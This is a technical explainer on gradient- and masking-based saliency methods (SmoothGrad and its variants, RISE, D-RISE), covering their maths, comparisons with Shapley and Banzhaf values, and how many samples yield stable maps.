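*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) treats the score as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. "Fast" means that the score rises and falls rapidly as a pixel's value changes, not that the photograph contains fine detail. Noise is only one of two things that affect each wave, and the paper takes the other from signal processing.

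Differentiating $\sin(kx)$ gives $k\cos(kx)$, so the gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency $k$. Mehrpanah and colleagues think this is one reason why raw gradient maps look noisy, since a tiny fast ripple in the score can dominate the gradient. Averaging over noise then multiplies the wave by $e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$, which suppresses fast waves most. Together, the two steps multiply a wave of height 1 in the score by $k\,e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$:

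| Frequency $k$ | Raw gradient | $\sigma$ = 0.01 | $\sigma$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

The product is largest at $k=1/\sigma$, which is 100 for $\sigma=0.01$ and 10 for $\sigma=0.1$. It acts as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle band and weakens slower and faster variation. A SmoothGrad map therefore mostly shows how the score varies at one scale, set by $\sigma$. A pixel whose effect on the score comes from fast variation can drop from first to last in the ranking as the noise increases.

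In an image, the noise changes all the pixels at once. Suppose that the score contains the wave $\sin(0.2s)$, where $s$ is the sum of 10,000 pixel values. The wave varies very slowly with any one pixel. But independent noise in 10,000 pixels gives the sum a standard deviation of $100\sigma$, so SmoothGrad shrinks this wave as much as a wave with $k$ = 20 in a single pixel. At $\sigma$ = 0.1, the wave loses 86% of its height. A pattern that the classifier uses across many pixels can therefore disappear from the map even if the score varies slowly with each pixel.

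### Squared gradients don't behave this way

Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the band-pass account to SmoothGrad-Squared with the formula

$$\mathbb E\big[(\nabla f)^2\big]=4\pi^2\int\|\omega\|^2\,\mathcal S_f(\omega)\,\mathcal S_{\sqrt p}(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

Here $\omega=k/2\pi$ is the frequency in cycles, $\mathcal S_f$ is the strength of the score's waves at each frequency, and $\mathcal S_{\sqrt p}$ is the same quantity for the square root of the noise density. For Gaussian noise, $\mathcal S_{\sqrt p}$ falls off as $e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}$. If the formula were right, more noise would also remove a wave from the squared map, and the map for the score with the fast wave would approach 1, the squared slope of the underlying line.

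Squaring the gradient and averaging directly gives a different answer:

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[(1+2\cos(200(x+\epsilon)))^2\big]=3+4e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x)+2e^{-2(200\sigma)^2}\cos(400x).$$

As $\sigma$ grows, this approaches 3. The line contributes 1 and the wave contributes 2, however strong the noise is.

The error is in the order of squaring and averaging. The average of the squared gradient is found by squaring first and then averaging, but in their appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace it with an expression that smooths the gradient with $\sqrt p$ and then squares the result. The two agree only if the gradient hardly changes from one noisy copy to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues do assume that the network responds linearly, which they call a strong assumption and connect with noise that stays close to the image. But if the gradient hardly changes, SmoothGrad has little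 variation to smooth out.

The four versions of the method approach different values for the same score:

| Version | Value with strong noise |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 |
| Average of absolute values | 1.44 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 3 |
| VarGrad | 2 |

All four stop depending on the exact brightness, but only SmoothGrad does so by removing the wave. The other three still reflect how strong the wave was. PAIR and MONAI square the gradients by default, so raising the noise level with those settings doesn't necessarily filter out fast variation. Mehrpanah and colleagues give a simpler argument for squaring, without the formula, which is that it keeps derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling.

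### The slope of the best straight line

A third description of SmoothGrad uses no derivatives. We add noise to many copies of the image, record the score of each copy, and fit a linear function of the pixel values to these scores by least squares. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited copies, the slopes of this fit equal the SmoothGrad map.

The proof takes two steps. When the noise in different pixels is independent, the least-squares slope for pixel $i$ is the covariance between the pixel's value and the score, divided by the variance of the pixel's value:

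$$\beta_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(\epsilon_i,\,S_c(x+\epsilon)\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The second step is a result known as Stein's lemma. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\,p(\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, so for a single pixel, integration by parts gives

$$\int f'(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=-\int f(x+\epsilon)\,p'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \epsilon\,f(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

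The left side is the average gradient and the right side is the covariance divided by $\sigma^2$. For the score with the fast wave, the right side again equals $1+2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x)$.

LIME, a widely used explanation method that needs only a model's outputs, fits a simple model to the scores of altered inputs. The equivalence with SmoothGrad holds for a simplified version that Agarwal and colleagues call C-LIME. Ordinary LIME gives more weight to altered copies that are close to the original input, penalises complicated fits and by default sorts feature values into bins. C-LIME does none of these, so the theorem doesn't show that SmoothGrad is equivalent to the LIME most people run.

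The slope of a straight line doesn't show how well the line fits. Suppose the score is $f(x)=-(x-0.5)^2$, where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, and the pixel is at 0.5, where the score is highest. Any change to the pixel lowers the score, but the best-fitting straight line is flat, so SmoothGrad gives zero at every noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out more generally that when the noise is symmetric around the image, the average gradient can't capture any effect that is the same in both directions. SmoothGrad-Squared detects the effect in this example, giving $4\sigma^2$.

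With unlimited copies, the linear fit explains a share of the variance in the scores equal to $\sigma^2\sum_i\beta_i^2$ divided by that variance. This share is zero for the symmetric score and 89% for the slow wave at $\sigma$ = 0.2, although the fit to the slow wave still misses the stretches where brightening the pixel lowers the score.

Because of this equivalence, anyone who can run a network could in principle estimate its SmoothGrad map without access to its weights. In practice, using gradients takes far less computation. A least-squares fit with 150,528 slopes has a unique solution only if there are more noisy copies than slopes, whereas a single backward pass gives a derivative for every pixel value.

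## How does RISE build a map from randomly masked images?

RISE also works from a model's outputs alone, but it needs only a few thousand runs because it hides and reveals large blocks of the image instead of changing each pixel value separately. Petsiuk and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random mask $M$, an array as large as the image, with 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it disappears.
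2. Multiply the image by the mask, which sets the hidden pixels to zero.
3. Run the model on the masked image and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat this for $N$ masks, average the masks with the recorded probabilities as weights, and divide by the mean mask value.

The last step follows from a definition of importance. Write $f(x\odot M)$ for the model's score on the masked image. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the expected score, given that the pixel is visible:

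$$R(\lambda)=\mathbb E\big[f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]=\sum_m f(x\odot m)\,P\big[M=m\mid M(\lambda)=1\big].$$

The sum runs over all possible masks $m$. If a mask hides $\lambda$, its conditional probability is zero. If it shows $\lambda$, its conditional probability is its ordinary probability divided by $P[M(\lambda)=1]$. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 0 or 1, one expression covers both cases:

$$P\big[M=m\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]=\frac{m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]}{P[M(\lambda)=1]}.$$

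The denominator equals the mean mask value $\mathbb E[M(\lambda)]$, again because the mask is 0 or 1. Substituting this into the sum, and replacing the sum over all masks with a random sample, gives the RISE estimator:

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb E[f(x\odot M)\,M(\lambda)]}{\mathbb E[M(\lambda)]}\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

### Coarse masks with soft edges

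Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid. RISE keeps each cell with probability 0.5 and hides the rest. It enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, making each cell about 37 pixels wide, and uses bilinear interpolation to blend neighbouring cells smoothly. It then cuts out a 224 × 224 window at a random position. The window can shift by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, so the cell boundaries fall in different places from mask to mask.

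Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently because a classifier's score can react erratically to slight changes in pixel values. They also argue that independent masking needs more samples, since it allows $2^{50176}$ different masks on a 224 × 224 image, compared with $2^{49}$ grid patterns. Interpolation avoids adding sharp artificial edges to the image and makes the final map smooth.

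The better argument for large cells is that a single pixel hardly affects the score. If every pixel had its own coin toss, all the masked images would look like the same picture under an even speckle of zeros, with about half of every region visible, and it would be hard to tell from their scores which region matters. The argument that large cells leave fewer possible patterns is weaker, because the error of a random average depends on how much the scores vary, not on how many patterns exist. Even with large cells there are $2^{49}$ patterns, or about 563 trillion, so 8,000 masks try only one in 70 billion.

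Interpolation has a price, because the mask now takes values between 0 and 1 and a pixel can be partly visible. The estimator still works, but each score counts in proportion to how visible the pixel was. For a fixed window position, the mask value at $\lambda$ is a weighted average of nearby cells, $M(\lambda)=\sum_j w_j(\lambda)\,m_j$, where $m_j$ is 1 if cell $j$ is visible and the weights add up to 1. The mean mask value is therefore $p=0.5$ everywhere, and

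$$\frac{\mathbb E[f\,M(\lambda)]}{p}=\sum_j w_j(\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb E[f\,m_j]}{p}=\sum_j w_j(\lambda)\,a_j,\qquad a_j=\mathbb E[f\mid m_j=1].$$

With unlimited masks, RISE finds an average score for each cell, enlarges this 7 × 7 table of scores with the same interpolation it used for the masks, and averages the result over the window positions.

This blurs the RISE map across neighbouring pixels, whereas SmoothGrad's map is not blurred this way. If a model's score depended only on how visible one pixel was, RISE would show a blob about 50 pixels wide at half its height above the background, or nearly a quarter of the image's width. A RISE map can't show pixel-level speckle even if the classifier does depend on scattered pixels, so the map's smoothness is not evidence about the model.

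### An example with four cells

The map is an enlarged table of cell averages, so a tiny grid can show what its values mean. An invented image has four cells, A to D, each independently visible with probability 0.5, which gives 16 equally likely masks. The model's score is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, regardless of the other cells.

A is visible in eight masks, all with a score of 0.9. The estimator computes (8 × 0.9)/16 = 0.45 and divides this by the mean mask value of 0.5, so A gets 0.9. B is also visible in eight masks, but A is visible in only four of these, and the other four score 0.1. The estimator computes (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/16 = 0.25 and divides by 0.5 again, so B gets 0.5. C and D also get 0.5.

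An irrelevant cell therefore gets the average score over all masks, not zero. If showing A lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.1 instead, A would get 0.1, which is still positive although the cell counts against the class. A value of 0.5 can mean a strong effect in one map and no effect in another. Whether a pixel counts for or against the class depends on whether its value is above or below the average masked score, and a heatmap that runs from the lowest value to the highest doesn't show where that average is. If a model returned 0.3 for every image, the exact map would be 0.3 everywhere, and stretching the colour scale over a map estimated from sampled masks would show only sampling error.

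### Comparison with a Shapley value

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. It classifies them by how they remove the parts, which model output they analyze and how they condense the results into one number per part. Only RISE uses the "mean when included", the paper's name for the conditional average above. The most common choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

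To compute a Shapley value for a cell, start with everything hidden and reveal the cells one at a time in a random order. Record how much the score changes when the cell appears, and average this change over all orders. With $d$ cells, and $u(S)$ for the score when only the cells in set $S$ are visible, the value of cell $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni j}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{j\})-u(S)\big].$$

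The values of all cells add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden image. A value of zero means that the cell made no difference on average, a natural reference point that RISE lacks.

RISE is closer to the Banzhaf value, which averages the same change in score over all sets $S$ with equal weight. At $p=0.5$ this is the mean score when the cell is visible minus the mean score when it is hidden. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE uses only the visible half of this comparison. For the ranking of the cells, though, nothing is lost. If $a_j$ is the mean score with the cell visible, $b_j$ the mean with it hidden and $\mu$ the mean over all masks, then $\mu=\tfrac12 a_j+\tfrac12 b_j$, and so

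$$a_j-b_j=2(a_j-\mu).$$

Subtracting the average score from a cell's exact RISE value and doubling the result gives the cell's Banzhaf value. The average score is the same for every cell, so the two values rank the cells in the same order.

This table shows how the measures differ on the four-cell image. In each row, the score is 0.9 when the stated condition holds and 0.1 otherwise. The last three columns give the value of each relevant cell, and irrelevant cells get 0 in all three.

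| Condition for a high score | RISE, relevant cell | RISE, irrelevant cell | Hiding one cell | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is visible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At least one of A, B, C is visible | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| A, B and C are all visible | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

When any one of A, B and C is enough for a high score, RISE still gives all three higher values than D, whereas hiding one cell at a time does not. But the gap is only 0.1, compared with 0.4 when A alone decides the score. A's RISE value is 0.9 in both cases, although A matters much less when B or C can replace it.

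The Shapley and Banzhaf values also differ in how they weight the number of visible cells. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other visible cells, from none to all of them. RISE and the Banzhaf value weight every pattern equally, and most patterns of 49 cells have about half the cells visible. About 95% of RISE's masks show between 18 and 31 cells. A RISE map therefore describes how the model behaves when roughly half the image is hidden, and RISE almost never tests the model on a nearly complete image.

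Covert and colleagues used census data to explain income predictions for 256 people with 30 combinations of removal and summary methods. The results from the mean when included differed by far the most from the others. They measured this difference as the distance between lists of feature scores, so the missing reference point could account for much of the gap even if the features were ranked in the same order.

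They also ranked the pixels of MNIST digits and measured how much the network's loss rose as they set the top-ranked pixels to zero. Higher scores are better on this test. The mean when included scored 9.5, close to the Shapley value's 10.3 and well above the Banzhaf value's 5.6. With the same distribution of masks, exact Banzhaf values would have ranked the pixels in the same order as the mean when included, so the difference between 9.5 and 5.6 probably comes from how they sampled the two quantities.

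### The original tests

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on ResNet50 and on VGG16, an older 16-layer network. On the ImageNet validation images, they explained the most probable class and computed deletion and insertion scores. They compared RISE with sliding-window occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the model because it combines the network's feature maps, weighted by gradients.

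| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column (lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion). But it also used the most computation of the methods that need only the model's outputs. It used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples and the sliding window needs about 441 positions. The table doesn't show which method is best for a fixed number of model runs. RISE's masks and the deletion score also both replace pixels with zero, and Covert and colleagues warn that a method can have an advantage when it removes pixels the same way the score does.

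The RISE scores are averages of three independent runs. For ResNet50, the standard deviations between runs were 0.0005 for deletion and 0.0006 for insertion, far smaller than the lead over LIME. For deletion on VGG16, the standard deviation was 0.0025 and the lead was 0.0034, so that result is less certain. These deviations are for scores averaged over a whole set of images, so individual maps could still change noticeably from run to run.

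The researchers also tested the maps with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's most salient point lies inside the box a person drew around the object. They used two collections of photographs with labelled objects, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, and took the other methods' results from earlier work. Those methods include CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and c-MWP, which traces a class score backwards through the network with a probabilistic winner-take-all rule.

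| Hits in the pointing game (%) | VOC, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | – | 90.6 | 58.4 |
| c-MWP | 80.0 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.9 | 55.6 |

RISE performed best on VGG16, by a wide margin on VOC, and ranked third of six methods on ResNet50. This is a good result for a method with no access to the network's weights, though the usual caveat about hand-drawn boxes applies.

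RISE maps for classes other than the top prediction can reveal mistakes that a map for the top class alone would miss, as two examples show. ResNet50 classified a photograph of several sheep as containing a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the map for "person" mainly highlighted the bird on the left. Once the model has processed the masked images, maps for other classes take almost no extra computation, because only the weights in the average change.

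The paper also shows failures, including some where RISE found the important features but left noise across the background. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this noise partly to the limited sample of masks, and say it occurs especially when objects vary in size. The estimator also helps explain it. An irrelevant pixel's expected value is the average score, not zero, and the formula divides by the pixel's expected visibility instead of its actual visibility in the sample. A background pixel that was visible slightly too often therefore looks slightly too important. This error matters most when the true contrast is small, like the 0.1 gap in the four-cell example.

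### Captions, detectors and transformers

RISE can explain any model that takes an image and returns a number. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word, given the image and the words before it, as that number. They made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", and another for "white", a word not in the caption. They presented this as a single demonstration and reported no scores for it.

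Object detectors are harder because they return many boxes, each with its own class probabilities, and the boxes change when parts of the image disappear. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE. They keep the random masks but replace the class probability with a measure of how well the detector still finds the original object. For every box that the detector proposes on a masked image, they multiply three numbers:

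- the overlap with the original box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together
- the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities
- the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, if it reports one

The mask's weight is the highest product among the proposals. Because the numbers are multiplied, a box in the wrong place scores low even if its class is right. Ordinary RISE can also run on a detector, but *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that the result mainly explains the class and doesn't address the box's position.

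D-RISE mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, this took about 70 seconds per image for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same set of runs was used for all the objects in an image. On COCO, D-RISE's most salient point fell inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 73% for raw gradients and 52% for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was also clearly better (0.562 against 0.456 and 0.405), but its deletion score of 0.044 barely beat the raw gradient's 0.046. The other two methods explained only the class probability, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of including the box's position.

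A test with a planted clue gives more direct evidence about faithfulness because the experimenters know something about what the model has learned. The researchers put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images, marked stop signs in a similar way, and trained YOLOv3 on these images. On normal test images, its accuracy fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, which suggests that it relied on the markers. When a dot placed elsewhere caused the model to detect a hydrant that wasn't there, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner. The researchers illustrate the result with examples but don't report how often the map highlighted the dot.

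D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply any box and class as the target. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the detector did respond to part of the object. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews D-RISE alongside newer methods for explaining detectors, such as BODEM and D-CLOSE.

RISE also works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token (a list of numbers). In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compare RISE and 12 other methods on eight networks, from convolutional ones to several kinds of transformer. RISE runs on all eight, whereas the two methods that depend on a transformer's attention run on only one. They find that rankings of methods from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers,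 so RISE may not beat other methods on transformers as it did on ResNet50 and VGG16.

A variant called Transformer Input Sampling samples tokens instead of masking pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that it locates important patches better. This variant is less general than RISE because the user has to control which tokens the model processes. The same review warns that randomly masked tissue may not resemble any real tissue, a problem that ordinary RISE shares.

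*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. If an explanation method designed for a particular network is more faithful than RISE, the study attributes the advantage to the method's fit with that network. If RISE is equally faithful, the specialised method adds nothing. This reasoning works only if RISE's blur and sampling error are small, since these errors could otherwise explain why the specialised method is more faithful.

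The main argument for using masking on models that combine images and language is that it doesn't need gradients. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that many of the best of these models let users submit inputs and read outputs but don't expose gradients. However, testing one mask can mean running an image encoder, combining its output with the prompt and generating text word by word. The original RISE settings use 8,000 masks per image, which would take a lot of computation for such a model.

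## How many samples does a stable map need?

SmoothGrad's 50 noisy copies and RISE's 8,000 masks are both random samples, so running either method again with a new seed gives a slightly different map. If single draws have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ independent draws has a typical error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Halving this sampling error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

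More samples can't make up for a poorly chosen noise level in SmoothGrad or poorly chosen masks in RISE. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis (Sakowicz, 2022), tests a variant of RISE that hides irregular polygons instead of squares. When all the masks for a map came from one random layout of polygons, maps from different seeds agreed poorly, and adding more masks soon stopped helping. With more than 100 layouts per map, the maps agreed about as well as RISE's do.

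For a SmoothGrad pixel, $s$ is the standard deviation of its derivative across the noisy copies, which is the square root of its VarGrad value. The gradients used to compute the map therefore also give an estimate of its error. Suppose a pixel's derivative has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. With 50 copies, the error is about 0.71, or 71% of the mean. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 2,500 copies.

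Sampling error can also brighten the background. If the map shows absolute values, a pixel whose true average is zero has an average brightness of about $0.8\,s/\sqrt n$. For $s$ = 5, that is 0.56 with 50 copies and 0.14 with 800. Some of the speckle in a SmoothGrad map can therefore come from the random noise SmoothGrad adds to the input.

### Why a RISE pixel can look important by luck

Take a pixel whose visibility has no effect on the score, and assume for now that masks are strictly 0 or 1. Each mask contributes $f\,M(\lambda)/p$ to the pixel's value, where $f$ is the score and $p$ is the keep probability. The scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Since $f$ and $M(\lambda)$ are independent, the variance of one contribution is

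$$\frac{\mathbb E[f^2]\,\mathbb E[M(\lambda)^2]}{p^2}-\mu^2=\frac{\mu^2+s^2}{p}-\mu^2=\frac{s^2}{p}+\mu^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $\mu$ = 0.5, $s$ = 0.2 and $p$ = 0.5, this is 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33. The error with 4,000 masks is $\sqrt{0.33/4000}$, or about 0.009.

About three quarters of the variance comes from the second term, which measures uneven coverage. The pixel is visible in 2,000 of the 4,000 masks on average, but the count typically differs from that average by about 32. Because RISE divides by the expected count, a pixel that is visible 2,032 times gets about 0.508 instead of 0.5.

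Dividing by the pixel's own visible count removes this term. The pixel's value is then the average of about 2,000 scores, with an error of $0.2/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.0045. The remaining error arises because the pixel may, by chance, have been visible slightly more often when the important regions were also visible. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution.

Subtracting the average score from every score before weighting the masks does a little better. It also gives irrelevant pixels an expected value of zero, the reference point that RISE otherwise lacks. None of these corrections needs another run of the model:

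| Calculation | Error with 4,000 masks | Masks needed for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the expected count | 0.0091 | 330,000 |
| Divide by the pixel's own count | 0.0045 | 80,000 |
| Subtract the average score first | 0.0032 | 40,000 |

The last improvement matters less than it seems to, because part of the error in the second row raises or lowers all the saliency values together, which doesn't change how the pixels rank.

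Coverage matters most when the model stays confident no matter what the mask hides. If the scores have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the published formula gives an error of 0.014 with 4,000 masks. Dividing instead by the number of masks that show the pixel reduces the error to 0.001.

RISE's real masks have soft edges, which even out the coverage somewhat. For the original example, bilinear blending and random shifts reduce the two errors to roughly 0.0065 and 0.0038. Neighbouring pixels also get similar mask values, so their errors are similar and appear as smooth blobs about the size of a grid cell rather than as speckle. A viewer could easily mistake these blobs for part of an explanation.

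### SmoothGrad at 50 copies and at 800

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies. *SAM* tested this quantitatively on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of its networks classified correctly. Two were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet50. The other two had the same architectures but had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. This made them less sensitive to small pixel changes but also lowered their accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet50.

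For each image, the researchers compared a SmoothGrad map made from 50 noisy copies of the image with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies, all at a noise level of 0.15. They also ran LIME with five different seeds and compared the first map with the other four. LIME hides random sets of superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and each image had 50 superpixels. The researchers ran the same seed test on Meaningful Perturbation. They also varied SmoothGrad's noise level and the patch size of sliding-window occlusion, but did not test RISE.

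| Average SSIM | SmoothGrad, 50 copies against more | LIME, new seed | Meaningful Perturbation, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

For the adversarially trained networks, 50 copies are nearly enough. This fits the error formula, because a gradient that changes little from one noisy copy to the next has a small $s$. For the ordinary networks, 50 copies leave a clear difference, even though the maps may look stable. In the image where the two ResNets differed most, the average similarity was 0.36 for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the adversarially trained one. The pixel differences between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps were also more than five times as large for the ordinary network.

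LIME benefits less from adversarial training. Its SSIM scores are higher for adversarially trained networks, but the researchers found no consistent advantage across their three similarity measures. They suggest that these networks learned to ignore small changes to individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many copies would be enough. If two maps share a true pattern with variance $v$ and each has independent sampling error with variance $e$, their SSIM is about $v/(v+e)$, leaving aside the small constants and any difference in brightness. Since $e$ is proportional to $1/n$, the reported averages can be converted to other sample sizes:

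| Copies in each of two independent maps | Estimated SSIM, GoogLeNet | Estimated SSIM, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

This assumes that each map in the study used fresh noise, and it has not been tested directly. It suggests that if the details of the map matter, a reasonable minimum for an ordinary network is a few hundred copies rather than 50, which is still far fewer model runs than RISE needs.

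### A stable average can hide unstable maps

*SAM* also measured how much the maps' accuracy scores changed. For LIME on the ordinary ResNet50 with different seeds, the insertion score of a single image had an average standard deviation of 0.042, around a mean of 0.722. For SmoothGrad with different numbers of copies, the average standard deviation was 0.039, about a fifth of the mean of 0.201.

These changes almost disappear when the scores are averaged over the dataset, because some images' scores rise while others fall. For LIME, changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. Insertion scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of that average across seeds can't have been more than about 0.005. Reporting one average per method, as is usual, would therefore make LIME look stable even though its individual maps are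 not.

The evidence for RISE has the same problem, because it also relies on averages over many images. Its average deletion score on ResNet50 had a spread of only 0.0005. In the pointing game, the hit rate varied by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points over three runs, which Petsiuk and colleagues took as a sign that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks.

Sakowicz repeated the ImageNet test with the same 8,000 masks per image, three runs and all 50,000 validation images. The spread in the deletion score was 0.0145, about 30 times as large as in the original paper. The thesis doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that Sakowicz measured the spread for each image and then averaged these spreads. A spread of 0.0145 in the average score itself is hardly plausible, because independent errors of that size in each image would make the average over 50,000 images vary by only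 0.00006.

The reproduction also differed from the original in its average insertion score, which was 0.658 rather than 0.727. Sakowicz checked the evaluation code and the numerical precision but couldn't find the cause. The spread is still informative because it is about 15% of the average deletion score of 0.099, so a comparison of two methods on one image could easily change with the seed.

The pointing game checks whether a map's most salient point falls inside the object's box. Over three runs, an image either gets the same result each time or splits two to one, and every split has the same standard deviation (0.47 or 0.58, depending on the formula). The thesis reports an average standard deviation of 0.043 for RISE on ResNet50. If this is also an average of per-image values, the result changed between runs for about 7% to 9% of the images.

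### How quickly does RISE settle?

Sakowicz measured this on 200 ImageNet photographs, making seven independent RISE maps for each setting. The table shows results for the 142 photographs with a single object, averaged over eight combinations of grid size and keep probability. The numbers after ± are the spread between runs.

| Masks | SSIM between runs | 1 − SSIM | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
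| 100 | 0.957 | 0.0428 | 0.125 ± 0.038 | 0.616 ± 0.052 |
| 250 | 0.982 | 0.0180 | 0.111 ± 0.030 | 0.639 ± 0.041 |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.0089 | 0.105 ± 0.025 | 0.651 ± 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.0043 | 0.098 ± 0.019 | 0.661 ± 0.027 |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.0012 | 0.091 ± 0.013 | 0.670 ± 0.017 |

The third column follows the theory closely. The gap between SSIM and 1 should be proportional to the squared error, so it should be inversely proportional to the number of masks. With 40 times as many masks, the gap fell by a factor of 36.

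The spread of the deletion and insertion scores fell more slowly, to about a third rather than the roughly one-sixth that the square-root rule alone would predict. This is probably because the scores depend on the order of the pixels, and pixels with nearly equal values can keep changing rank after the map has stabilized. The average scores also improved with more masks, mostly within the first 1,000. Using too few masks therefore makes RISE look worse on average as well as less consistent.

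An SSIM of 0.999 doesn't prove that two RISE maps agree in detail. RISE maps are smooth, so values hardly vary within each small SSIM window. The constants in the SSIM formula can then outweigh the variances and push the result towards 1. Sakowicz also compared maps made with 50,000 masks each, more than six times as many as the original settings use. On a 7 × 7 grid with a keep probability of 0.3, SSIM was 0.998 and the rank correlation was 0.995, but a correlation based on the direction of local edges was only 0.89.

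Finer grids need more masks to produce a stable map. With 4,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.5, the spread of the insertion score rose from 0.015 on a 4 × 4 grid to 0.028 on a 9 × 9 grid. The error of an irrelevant pixel doesn't depend on the grid size in the formula above, so the spread probably rose because a smaller cell has less effect on the score and is harder to distinguish from the background. Sakowicz found that grids finer than 12 × 12 gave noisy maps unless there were more than 10,000 masks.

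### The goldfish that would not converge

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They ran RISE three times on ResNet50 with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the original number. They counted a map as converged if the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of every pair of runs was below 2,000. Only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images passed. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the three final maps were almost indistinguishable, but some pairs had still been above the threshold at 8,000 masks.

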